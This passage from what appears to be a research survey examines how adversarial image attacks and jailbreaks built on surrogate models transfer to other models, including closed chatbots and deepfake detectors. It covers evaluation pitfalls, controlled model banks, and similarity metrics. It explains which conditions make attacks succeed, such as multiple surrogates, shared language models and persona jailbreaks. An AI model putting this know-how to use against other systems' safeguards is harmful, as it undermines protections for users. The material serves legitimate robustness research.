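Taking the maximum also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, about 18% of the inputs that drew ten harmless replies will still count as jailbreaks. Testers therefore need a more accurate judge when they use the maximum than when they use the mean.

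Repeated sampling is expensive at a large scale. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and could collect more than 100,000 replies from each of 20 models because all the models were open.

### How much the attacker may change

Attacks on images usually limit how much any colour value can change. Yuan and colleagues varied only this limit in their attack, which they tested on three closed models with 100 pairs of images. The average success rate was 4.0% at a limit of 4, 28.3% at 8, 60.0% at 16 and 80.0% at 32. Most of the tests on closed models described above used 16, but the test with the Roaccutane photograph used 32. Two tests with different limits therefore cannot show which model is more robust.

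The limit is also a poor guide to what a person would notice, because a change of 16 may stand out in a clear sky and disappear in grass. Some papers limit visible damage instead. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) required an average score of at least 0.4 on an index of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. For six of their 13 attacks, they tried changes of up to 0.3 of the full colour range, or about 76 on the scale of 255. Their success rates are not comparable with those at a limit of 16.

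Text jailbreaks rarely have such a limit. Some attacks add a string to the end of a request, while others put the request into a role-play or another language. A test that permits both gives the attacker far more options than one that permits only the first, but papers may report either result as a jailbreak success rate.

### What the surrogate and target share

When Alecci and colleagues tried to test large technology companies' models through the official interfaces, they needed data to train a surrogate but did not know what data the companies had used. Most published experiments avoided this difficulty by training the surrogate and the target on the same dataset. Because attacks tend to transfer better between models trained on similar data, such experiments may overstate what an attacker with different data could achieve.

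Suya and colleagues found the same bias in their survey of image attacks. They sorted attackers by whether their data overlapped completely, partly or not at all with the target's. Most work on attacks that send no queries assumed complete overlap. They found none designed for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly with the target's. This is probably the most common real case, since anyone can collect large numbers of roughly suitable images from the internet.

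This criticism mostly doesn't apply to tests on closed chatbots. These tests use public models as surrogates, which a real attacker could also download, and the testers don't set how much the surrogates' training data overlaps with the target's. But nobody outside the company can say how large that overlap is, so a high success rate on one closed model gives little basis for predicting the rate on another.

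Alecci and colleagues responded with a framework named after three mismatches between attacker and target: dataset source, model architecture and class balance (the share of training examples in each class). Each of the three can match or differ, which gives eight cases. To test them, they collected images from Bing and from Google for three tasks: telling cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes, and men from women. They then trained 72 models, using three architectures and four class balances from 50/50 to 20/80, and ran almost 13,000 tests. They altered only images that the model had already classified correctly.

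Architecture mattered most, with attacks transferring much better when the surrogate and target had the same one. Alecci and colleagues describe attacks between different architectures as almost unsuccessful. In those cases, crude edits such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square often did better than attacks computed on a surrogate. Across all eight cases, the crude edits did better in 24% to 30% of the comparisons, depending on the task.

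Class balance in the target's training data also affected the success rate. When a target had learned from few examples of one class, attackers could easily make it misread images of that class, but could hardly ever make it misread images of the other. A success rate averaged over both classes would hide this difference, which matters for tasks such as malware detection, where the harmful class is often the rare one.

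The evidence on the effect of data source is weaker, even though shared data was the main criticism behind the framework. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison cannot show how much the mismatch lowers the success rate. They also report a statistically significant difference on the cats-and-dogs task, where they describe the two distributions as almost overlapping.

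In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the framework to five programs that detect manipulated faces. They kept the class balance fixed, which left four cases, and limited changes to 9 out of 255. The table includes two standard attacks, PGD, which takes many steps, and FGSM, which takes one. It also includes FPBA, which was designed for this kind of detector.

| Target and images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
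|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, familiar images | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Different detector, familiar images | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Same detector, unfamiliar images | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Different detector, unfamiliar images | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

PGD had an 89.8% success rate on a different detector, whereas attacks in the 2023 tests almost always failed to transfer across architectures. "A different architecture" evidently covers a wide range of conditions, so a report needs to name both the source and target models.

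The last two rows do not answer the shared-data criticism, because the attacker still had the target's training data. Serrano and colleagues trained every surrogate and every target on FaceForensics++ and took only the attacked images from a second collection, Celeb-DF-v2. The rates near 50% are also hard to interpret, because they appear to include images that the detector would have misclassified without an attack. The detectors were already much less accurate on Celeb-DF-v2, and a detector that guessed at random between real and fake would be wrong half the time.

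The choice of images had a larger effect on how well a defence appeared to work. Serrano and colleagues retrained the detectors on altered images from all three attacks and all five designs. For attacks transferred from a different detector, this cut the average success rate from 68.7% to 6.2% on familiar images, but on unfamiliar images the rate rose from 55.8% to 57.0%. A developer who tested only on familiar images would have reported an elevenfold improvement that was absent on unfamiliar ones.

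### Comparing attacks on equal terms

When papers use different set-ups, a new attack can look better than earlier ones because the earlier ones faced a harder test. Several groups have tried to fix this by running many attacks under common conditions. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in a shared codebase, *BlackboxBench*, and ran 14,950 evaluations on two image datasets. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested those in each category on the same images and targets, with the same limit on how much an image could be changed.

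Some attacks presented as improvements did worse than an older one in Wang and colleagues' test. The older attack, VMI-FGSM, had an average success rate of 48.8%, excluding the surrogate model. Two later attacks of the same type, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 31.0% and 34.9%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which had compared a new attack only with weaker attacks or different kinds of attack. The field still advanced, since the best attack of this type reached 75.7%.

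Suya and colleagues propose the stricter rule that every attack in a comparison should have the same information. In their example from query attacks, a published method needed an average of 1,242 queries per image and an older method needed 2,317, but only the newer method had the help of four surrogate models. Suya and colleagues gave the older method the same surrogates. They first tried images built on the surrogates, and used queries only for those that failed. The older method's average dropped to 117 queries, less than a tenth of the newer method's average.

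They also argue against giving every attack the same number of steps, as most papers do. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they let it run longer. It did slightly worse than a competitor at equal numbers of steps but better at equal running time, because each of its steps took about half as long. They recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing attacks by running time. Wang and colleagues stopped every iterative attack after ten steps, so by this standard their ranking for the easier goal is provisional.

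Running an attack for more steps can lower its success rate. On a target trained to resist attacks, Suya and colleagues saw one attack's success rate peak after about ten steps and then decline. The attacker could not have predicted this from the surrogates, where success reached 100% almost immediately and stayed there. A tester who picks the best stopping point afterwards has used the target's answers, so the result no longer measures a transfer-only attack.

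The attacker's resources also include the surrogate models. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP surrogates with one, their attack's success rate fell from 76.8% to 23.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 44.5% to 6.0% on GPT-5.4.

### What a report must state

A reader can interpret a transfer rate only if the report gives:

- the goal, and whether the rate leaves out inputs that the target already got wrong
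- the judge, its instructions and threshold, and how often it passes replies to inputs without an attack
- the number of replies per input, the sampling settings, and whether the rate uses one reply, the mean or the maximum
- the limit on changes and how the tester measured it
- the surrogates, and what is known about the architecture, training data and class balance they share with the target
- whether any average includes the surrogate itself
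- how long the attack ran, and whether the target's replies influenced its settings or stopping point
- the inputs, the exact version of the target and the date of the test

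## Why developers cannot tell which design choices limit transfer

A tester can report all of this and still not know why an attack failed. A developer whose model stops 80% of transferred attacks would like to know which of its features deserve the credit, since many of them cost money and some make the model less useful. The question has an exact form. Take two versions of a target that differ in one design choice and in nothing else, $t_1$ with the choice and $t_0$ without it. For attacks built on surrogate $s$, the effect of the choice is

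$$\Delta_s = \text{ASR}_{s \to t_1} - \text{ASR}_{s \to t_0}$$

If $\Delta_s$ is negative, the design choice limits transfer from that surrogate. But a developer normally builds only one of the two versions, so it can measure only one of the two transfer rates needed to calculate $\Delta_s$.

### What released models leave unsettled

Developers could instead compare models that already exist. Suppose a tester tries the same attacks on four hypothetical models.

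| Invented model | Training data | Size | Filter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open web | Small | No | 60% |
| B | Open web | Small | No | 56% |
| C | Licensed | Large | Yes | 22% |
| D | Licensed | Large | Yes | 18% |

The first two models average 58% and the last two 20%, so the three differences together lower the rate by 38 points. Call the separate effects $d$ for data, $z$ for size and $f$ for the filter. If the effects simply add up, the table yields a single equation:

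$$d + z + f = -38$$

Developers cannot tell from the 38-point drop alone how much the filter, the training data and the model's size each contribute. The filter may account for the whole drop, or it may lower the rate by 50 points while the larger size raises it by 12. Testing a hundred more models of these two kinds would measure the drop more precisely but would not separate the three effects. Testing a fifth model with a different combination of features would help. If a large model with licensed data and no filter came out at 55%, the filter would account for 35 of the 38 points. Data and size would together account for the other 3, either because neither matters much or because two large effects nearly cancel.

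Companies change many things between models and publish few of them, so real releases are hard to compare. Even when researchers can inspect the models, it is hard to separate the effects of several differences. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira describe an earlier test of four detectors adapted from competition entries. The detectors differed in classifier, face extraction method, preprocessing and training procedure all at once, so the test could not isolate what made attacks transfer.

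A large number of model pairs does not by itself show which features of a target limit transfer. The 20 released models that Angell and colleagues tested form 380 ordered pairs but include only 20 targets, enough to separate the effects of at most 19 target features. This limit matters less for predicting transfer, which was their purpose, than for explaining it.

To separate the effects of design choices on transfer completely, a developer would have to train a model for every combination of choices. Ten yes-or-no choices give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ models. If the developer assumes that each choice has the same effect regardless of the others, 12 well-chosen combinations are enough, because there are only 11 numbers to estimate (a baseline and ten effects). If any two choices may influence each other's effects, there are 45 more numbers to estimate, one for each pair, and the developer needs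 at least 56 models.

Testing a defence in only one system means assuming that its effect doesn't depend on the other defences present, which is a poor assumption. Suppose refusal training halves an attack's success rate from 80% to 40% when there are no other defences. If a filter already blocks nine in ten attacks, the same training lowers the rate from 8% to 4%. A developer who tested the training only with the filter in place would see a drop of 4 percentage points instead of 40 and conclude that the training hardly matters.

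### A choice limits transfer only from some surrogates

The formula for $\Delta_s$ includes a surrogate, so a design choice has a separate effect for each surrogate, and these effects are sometimes in opposite directions. Awad and colleagues showed this for adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model to classify altered images correctly. They built attacks on four small image classifiers, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tried them on eight larger classifiers, again in both versions. The table gives the targets' accuracy on the altered images, so a higher figure means better resistance.

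| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% | +15.21 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% | −13.42 |

Adversarial training raised the target's accuracy by 15.21 points against attacks from ordinary surrogates but lowered it by 13.42 points against attacks from adversarially trained ones. If a share $p$ of attacks comes from adversarially trained surrogates, the average change is $15.21(1-p) - 13.42p$ points, which is zero when $p$ is about 0.53. So whether this defence works depends on which surrogates attackers use, which the developer does not control and attackers can change.

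Awad and colleagues explain the result by the image features that the two kinds of model use. When they traced which pixels influenced a classifier's answer on a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disrupts the animal's shape would affect every model that relies on shape. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few example images.

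Awad and colleagues trained the adversarial versions themselves but downloaded the ordinary ones, so the comparison probably also reflects other differences in training. The figures are raw accuracies, and the adversarially trained models classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered images correctly, so part of their deficit in the second row may have nothing to do with the attack.

With text jailbreaks, the request and the attack string also matter. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines 100 strings per request, built with different random seeds, on four open models. Some strings failed on the request they were built for but worked on other requests. A developer who measures the effect of a design choice with one batch of strings may get a different result with another.

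### What a developer's own training runs can settle

Developers know their own designs, keep earlier versions and can train new ones, so one might object that they do not need released models.

The objection is right for some choices. A developer can switch a filter, an image-cleaning step or a system prompt on and off without retraining, and run the same attacks both ways. Jia and colleagues did the equivalent from outside by adding a median filter and JPEG compression to their tests. If four of the ten choices are of this kind, the full design needs only 64 trained models, each tested in 16 configurations. Choices that a developer can change only by retraining, such as the data or the architecture, are harder to test.

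Google's researchers could test how design choices affect transfer by using a small model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a program that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right malware scanner. With access to the target's weights, they could make it misidentify about 90% of files. An attack that was built on one retrained copy and tried on another, changing ten bytes per file, succeeded only 35% of the time. The copies had the same architecture but differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Using a different architecture lowered the rate further, but attacks built on several retrained models at once succeeded almost as often as attacks that used the target's weights.

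To measure how much a new architecture limits transfer, a developer should compare the new model with a retrained model of the old architecture. Suppose attacks built on the old model succeed 90% of the time on that model, 35% on a retrained model with the same architecture, and 30% on a new model with a different one. Retraining would account for 55 points of the 60-point drop, and the new architecture for only 5. Without testing the retrained model, the developer might attribute all 60 points to the architecture.

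Chance differences between training runs can also hide the effect of a design choice. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and changed only the random seed. The networks' accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified robustness varied widely, averaging 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Certified robustness here is the share of 100 test images for which a program could prove that no change below a small limit would alter the network's answer.

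If attack success rates varied that much, the difference between one run with a design choice and one run without it would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 28.9 \approx 41$ points, even if the choice had no effect. To reduce the standard error of the difference to 5 points, a developer would need 67 runs of each version. Transfer may well vary less. The 28.9 points describe variation in certified robustness, which is a different measure, and come from the limit at which the networks differed most. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Even with that much variation, a developer would need 12 runs of each version.

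*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that language models have the same problem. It covers 150 models, six for each of 25 mixtures of training data. The researchers preregistered their main analysis for 24 of the mixtures, and the results closely matched those for the first mixture. So a single jailbreak that works on an old model but fails on its successor is weak evidence about the effect of anything the developer changed on purpose.

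A company can train a file classifier many times, but it will not train its largest model a dozen times to measure the effect of one design choice. Its training runs also have much in common. If all its models were trained on data from the same source, for example, it cannot tell from its records how a different source would affect transfer.

### Forty vision-language models

The alternative is a controlled model bank, a set of models trained to differ only in chosen respects. The study of image jailbreaks by Schaeffer and colleagues comes close to using one. Most of its models came from Prismatic, a public collection. Each Prismatic model has a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network called the connector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 models by combining six language models with three choices of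 encoder.

They built image jailbreaks on 30 of these models one at a time, then on three groups of eight. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and helpful the replies were, and converted its ratings to a scale from 0% to 100%. The near-total failure to transfer described earlier did not visibly depend on whether the surrogate and target shared an encoder or a language model, or on whether the language model had had safety training.

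Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions in which transfer should be easy. They tested four models that shared an encoder, a language model and the connector's random starting weights. One was trained on a single dataset, and the others on that dataset plus one or two more. An image built on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself.

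In the checkpoint test described earlier, further training on the same data gradually weakened the attack. The attack transferred best to checkpoints saved a quarter and half of a pass through the data later, and less well to those saved after one and two passes. The last checkpoint scored only about 10 points higher with the attack than without it. Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores vary that much from random sampling alone, so the attack may have stopped working by then.

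One small change in training blocked transfer. Developers can train the connector and the language model together from the start, or train the connector alone first and then train both. Adversarial images built on a model trained the first way had no effect on a model trained the second way, even though the two models had started out identical.

Finally, the researchers took nine closely related models, set each aside in turn as the target, and built an attack image using the other eight. Scores on the target came close to the maximum for every model except the one whose connector was first trained alone. Earlier groups of eight surrogates had failed, so the number of surrogates was not enough and they also had to resemble the target.

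Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two explanations for the general failure to transfer. The first is the connector, since changing how it was trained was enough to stop transfer. The second is that there are so many possible images that the optimisation can find one that exploits peculiarities of the particular models being attacked. A text string of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about $10^{104}$ forms, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one.

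They do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they have no mathematical definition of the "highly similar" models that allowed transfer.

When almost every transfer rate is near zero, developers cannot use a bank of models to tell which design choices limit transfer. Attacks transferred no better here between models that shared a language model, but perhaps only because their connectors differed and had already stopped the attack. In that case, the connectors would have hidden any effect of the language model, as a filter can.

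### What the connector was hiding

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports this suspicion. It proposes that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representation, the numbers it computes from the input, usually cannot. It argues that an image acts on the language model much like an attack on its internal representation, because the image reaches the language model only through the connector.

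They prove the distinction for a simple case. Let a network compute $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ internal numbers and $w$ gives the weight of each. A second network uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input harms both equally. Now add a change $\delta$ to the internal numbers instead. The output moves by $w \cdot \delta$ in the first network and by $w \cdot Q\delta$ in the second. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the most damaging change for the first network, the second suffers on average a fraction of the harm of about

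$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

in absolute size, and half the time the change pushes its output the other way. With 4,096 internal numbers, the fraction is about 1.2%. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof illustrates the idea without showing that it explains the failures.

Gupta and colleagues returned to the Prismatic models and built text jailbreaks on two models at a time (the surrogates), then tried each jailbreak on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the target had the same language model as the surrogates, although sharing a language model had seemed irrelevant to image jailbreaks. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

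In another test, the researchers skipped the connector and optimised changes directly on its output, the numbers that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer. The language models shared a weakness, and the differences between their connectors had kept the image attacks from reaching it. A developer who had seen only the 2024 results might have thought it safe to build on a popular open language model. The follow-up suggests that this is safe only while attacks have to come through the connector.

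The explanation fits image jailbreaks better than image attacks in general. Many of the 2026 image attacks on closed chatbots transfer well. They make one picture resemble another to the encoder, which may transfer more easily than steering the language model into helping with a crime. Gupta and colleagues did not test that difference, and they studied only models with a separate connector.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

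Mamede and colleagues built the most complete bank of this kind. Each of their models looks at a picture of a face and decides whether it is real or manipulated. They varied three things:

- the backbone, meaning the design of the network, with three convolutional networks and three transformers
- the pretraining, either on ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects or on face recognition
- the manipulated images used in training, which showed swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces or all four

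Training every combination gave $6 \times 2 \times 5 = 60$ detectors. An attack may transfer from one detector to another but not back, so each pair counts in both directions, giving $60 \times 59 = 3{,}540$ ordered pairs.

Two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, altered the same 2,000 manipulated images to make each detector classify them as real, changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. AutoAttack combines several standard methods, while CW-EOT searches for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, on average, against the detectors they were built on, so weak attacks cannot explain low transfer.

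To find the effect of sharing a backbone, Mamede and colleagues compared only pairs that matched in everything else:

1. They sorted the pairs by the pretraining and training images of the surrogate and of the target. This gives $2 \times 5 \times 2 \times 5 = 100$ groups, each with 36 combinations of backbones.
2. In each group they averaged the success rates of the six pairs with the same backbone, and separately those of the 30 pairs with different backbones.
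3. They subtracted the second average from the first.
4. They averaged the differences over all groups, giving each group equal weight.

For instance, if same-backbone pairs in one group averaged 30% and the other pairs averaged 8%, that group would contribute a difference of 22 points. In ten groups, the surrogate and target also have the same pretraining and training images, so a same-backbone pair is a detector paired with itself. That makes the attack direct rather than a transfer, so these groups are excluded and the result is based on the remaining 90.

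The same procedure gives 870 groups for pretraining and 132 for training images, excluding detectors trained on all four kinds of manipulation because their data overlaps with every other detector's. A fourth comparison, with 100 groups, tests whether attacks transfer better between different backbones when both are convolutional or both are transformers. The table gives the increase in success rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

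| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training images | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Type of backbone | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

The 3,540 pairs are not independent, because each detector appears in 118 of them. Mamede and colleagues therefore recalculated each result with one detector left out at a time and based the intervals on how much the results varied. All eight increases remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The order of the largest effects also stayed the same when they removed any one backbone or training set.

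A developer who tested only with AutoAttack would conclude that an unusual backbone is the best protection and that unusual training images hardly matter. With CW-EOT, training images matter more than the backbone. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone react similarly to small changes in the input, that detectors trained on the same images rely on similar cues, and that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. They did not measure either similarity directly.

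Pretraining also matters for transfer between language models. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built jailbreaks on several public language models and tried them on five fine-tuned variants of each. The jailbreaks worked considerably better on variants of the model they were built on than on variants of unrelated models. Fine-tuning evidently leaves many of the original weaknesses in place. But the unrelated models differed in architecture, training and data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences limited transfer.

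Even in the detector bank, the two pretraining groups differed in more than their pretraining. Mamede and colleagues searched for suitable training settings for the detectors pretrained on faces, and used other settings for those pretrained on ImageNet. Most detectors in one group also scaled colour values differently from most in the other. These differences may account for some of the 21.25 points.

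The table also shows the effect of the surrogate and target sharing a property, so it does not show that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Mamede and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer more easily in one direction than the other between groups of models, such as transformers and convolutional networks, and found no significant difference in any of six tests. The practical lesson is to make a model unlike the attackers' surrogates, but a developer can only guess what those are.

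A detector that differs from the attacker's surrogate models is less protected than one would expect from the average success rates. Across all pairs of surrogate and target, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%. Mamede and colleagues also calculated an oracle rate, which counts an image as a success if an attack from at least one of a set of surrogates works. With both attacks, the oracle rate was 96.37% when they allowed every detector except the target as a surrogate. It was still 64.48% when they excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or whose training images included all the manipulations the target had learned from.

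The strict rate is an upper bound for this bank, because it gives the attacker the best of 60 or 80 attempts on each image. An attacker with a single attempt would not know which surrogate to use. Still, a developer who had avoided every surrogate's backbone and training data, and looked only at the average, would have badly overestimated the protection this gave.

The main weakness of the bank is that Mamede and colleagues trained each of the 60 detectors only once, all with the same random seed. Averaging over many groups should reduce some of the chance variation between runs, and the intervals reflect part of it. But no two detectors in the bank differ only by chance, so it cannot show how well attacks transfer between detectors that share every design and training choice. Training each detector again with a different seed would have filled the ten missing groups and supplied the baseline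 that Nasr and colleagues had for Magika.

### From small banks to large closed models

A bank of small models can disprove a general claim about design, because one good counterexample is enough, whatever the size of the models. The 19.03 points under CW-EOT count against the claim that training data hardly affects transfer, and the text jailbreaks on the Prismatic models count against the claim that sharing a language model never matters.

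A bank of models is much less useful for measuring the effect of a design choice in a large closed model. The detectors choose between two answers and have no refusal training or filter. Many were also mediocre. On a mixture of all four manipulations, their average score was 75.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The vision-language models are closer to commercial chatbots, but their language models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the attacks had little success except between closely related models.

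Model size could change the results in either direction. Gupta and colleagues point to work arguing that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If so, attacks might transfer more easily between large models than between the small models in a bank. Private training data and different methods of refusal training could make transfer harder. Researchers could train the same bank at several sizes and see whether the effects grow or shrink, but they would still have to extrapolate far beyond the largest model they could afford to train.

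The 150 language models give a rough idea of how well a bank of models can stand in for one outside it. Their corrected correlation with a released model averaged 0.636 and ranged from 0.443 to 0.704, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of 0.636 corresponds to about 40% of the variation, so researchers can learn something about the released model from the bank but cannot predict which jailbreaks will work on it.

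A developer can at least test such an extrapolation. If a small bank suggests that a design choice lowers transfer by 20 points, the developer can train two large models that differ only in that choice and check whether the effect is roughly that big. This works only if the effect exceeds the variation between training runs. An outsider cannot run this test on a closed model, because only the company can train the second version.

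## Predicting transfer from the similarity of two models

Predicting whether attacks will transfer between two finished models by measuring how similar they are would take much less computing than training extra models. Angell and colleagues propose a way to do this for jailbreaks. They hypothesize that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from its input. Two models that represent text similarly would then share the flaw, and a jailbreak that works on one would tend to work on the other. If so, a tester could measure the similarity on harmless text, without running any attacks.

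### An older theory based on gradients

The idea that likeness explains transfer is older than chatbots. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked it out for small classifiers. An attack on a classifier raises its loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets an input more badly wrong. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at the original input. If the attacker moves the input a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $g_s$, the target's loss rises by about

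$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon \, S \, R$$

Demontis and colleagues use these two quantities and a third to explain transfer:

- The size of the target's gradient, $S = \lVert g_t \rVert$, gives how sharply the target's loss responds to small changes. A target with large gradients is easier to attack, whatever the surrogate.
- The alignment of the two gradients, $R = \dfrac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s \rVert \, \lVert g_t \rVert}$, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
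- The variability of the surrogate's loss, $V = \mathbb{E}_D[\ell_s^2] - \mathbb{E}_D[\ell_s]^2$, is the variance of the loss $\ell_s$ at the attacked input across surrogates trained on different samples of data $D$. If it is large, the attack has probably exploited an accident of one training sample.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with $g_t = (3, 4)$, $g_s = (1, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The target's gradient has size 5 and the alignment is 0.6, so the target's loss rises by $0.5 \times 5 \times 0.6 = 1.5$. An attacker with white-box access to the target would follow $g_t$ itself and raise the loss by 2.5.

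Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. For the digits, they trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times. The better aligned two classifiers were, the closer a transferred attack came to the success of a direct one. Attacks from simple surrogates, whose loss varied less, transferred better on average, even when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the data.

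The theory is of limited use for closed chatbots. $S$ and $R$ both require the target's gradients, so an outsider can compute only $V$. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure alignment directly on a closed target. Gradient size is also a poor way to compare different kinds of model. In the digit test, a form of logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. The formula also assumes small changes to the input, which text does not allow.

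### Counting shared neighbours

Angell and colleagues use a score that needs no gradients, called mutual nearest-neighbour similarity. It measures how often two models agree about which prompts are alike. The computation has four steps:

1. Give both models the same harmless prompts. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions.
2. For each prompt, record the numbers that each model has computed at the last token, four-fifths of the way through its layers.
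3. Within each model, find the $k$ prompts whose numbers are closest to those of each prompt, and draw an arrow to each of them. Angell and colleagues set $k$ to 100.
4. Count the arrows that appear in both models, and divide by the number that appear in at least one.

If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of arrows in models A and B, the score is

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Here is an invented example with five prompts and $k = 1$. For simplicity, each model represents a prompt by a single number, whereas a real model would use thousands.

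| Prompt | Number in A | Nearest in A | Number in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0 | Soup recipe | 0 | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | 2 | Soup poem | 10 | Bread recipe |
| Soup poem | 3 | Soup recipe | 50 | Rain poem |
| Rain poem | 7 | Rain forecast | 60 | Soup poem |
| Rain forecast | 8 | Rain poem | 90 | Rain poem |

Model A mostly groups the prompts by subject and model B by type of text. The bread recipe has the same nearest neighbour in both models, and so does the rain forecast. Each model has five arrows and two appear in both, so there are eight different arrows and the score is $2/8 = 0.25$. The larger numbers in model B don't affect the score, because it depends only on the order of the distances. For the same reason, the score can compare models whose representations have different lengths.

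If two models share $s$ of the 100 neighbours per prompt on average, their score is $s/(200 - s)$. A score of 0.5 therefore means about 67 shared neighbours, and Angell and colleagues rarely saw a higher score. Two models with randomly chosen neighbours would share about one in 100 and score 0.005, so even a score of 0.2 is far above chance.

### How well the score predicted transfer

The prediction depends on both the similarity of the two models and the jailbreak's strength on the surrogate, measured by its mean score over ten replies. Angell and colleagues asked how well this strength predicts success on the target, and whether it predicts better when the two models are similar.

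They measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counted as half. For example, if five jailbreaks have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and only those at 0.9 and 0.4 succeed on the target, there are six pairs of a success and a failure. The success is stronger in five of them, so the AUROC is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

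The AUROC depends only on the order of the jailbreaks, so it can be 1 even if only ten of 10,000 jailbreaks work on the target, provided those ten were the strongest on the surrogate. Angell and colleagues use "strong transfer" in this test to mean that the surrogate predicts well which jailbreaks work on the target, not that many of them do.

They used the 20 open models and 10,329 inputs described earlier. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The similarity score is the same in both directions, so they averaged the two AUROCs of each pair, reducing 380 ordered pairs to 190 results. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity therefore predicted strong transfer, but low similarity did not reliably predict weak transfer.

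In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose. It was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which would be encouraging for work on large closed models. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so this result comes from just 15 pairs. Angell and colleagues also chose to measure similarity four-fifths of the way through the layers because that depth predicted transfer best, so the score would probably predict transfer somewhat less well on new models.

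The dissimilar pairs may show strong transfer because some jailbreaks work on many models and others on hardly any, so a jailbreak's strength on almost any surrogate helps predict its strength on the target. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version of the study published in 2026, reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those that disguise the request in a cipher. Two models could both be vulnerable to personas and misread ciphers, and so have a high AUROC, without sharing any subtler weakness.

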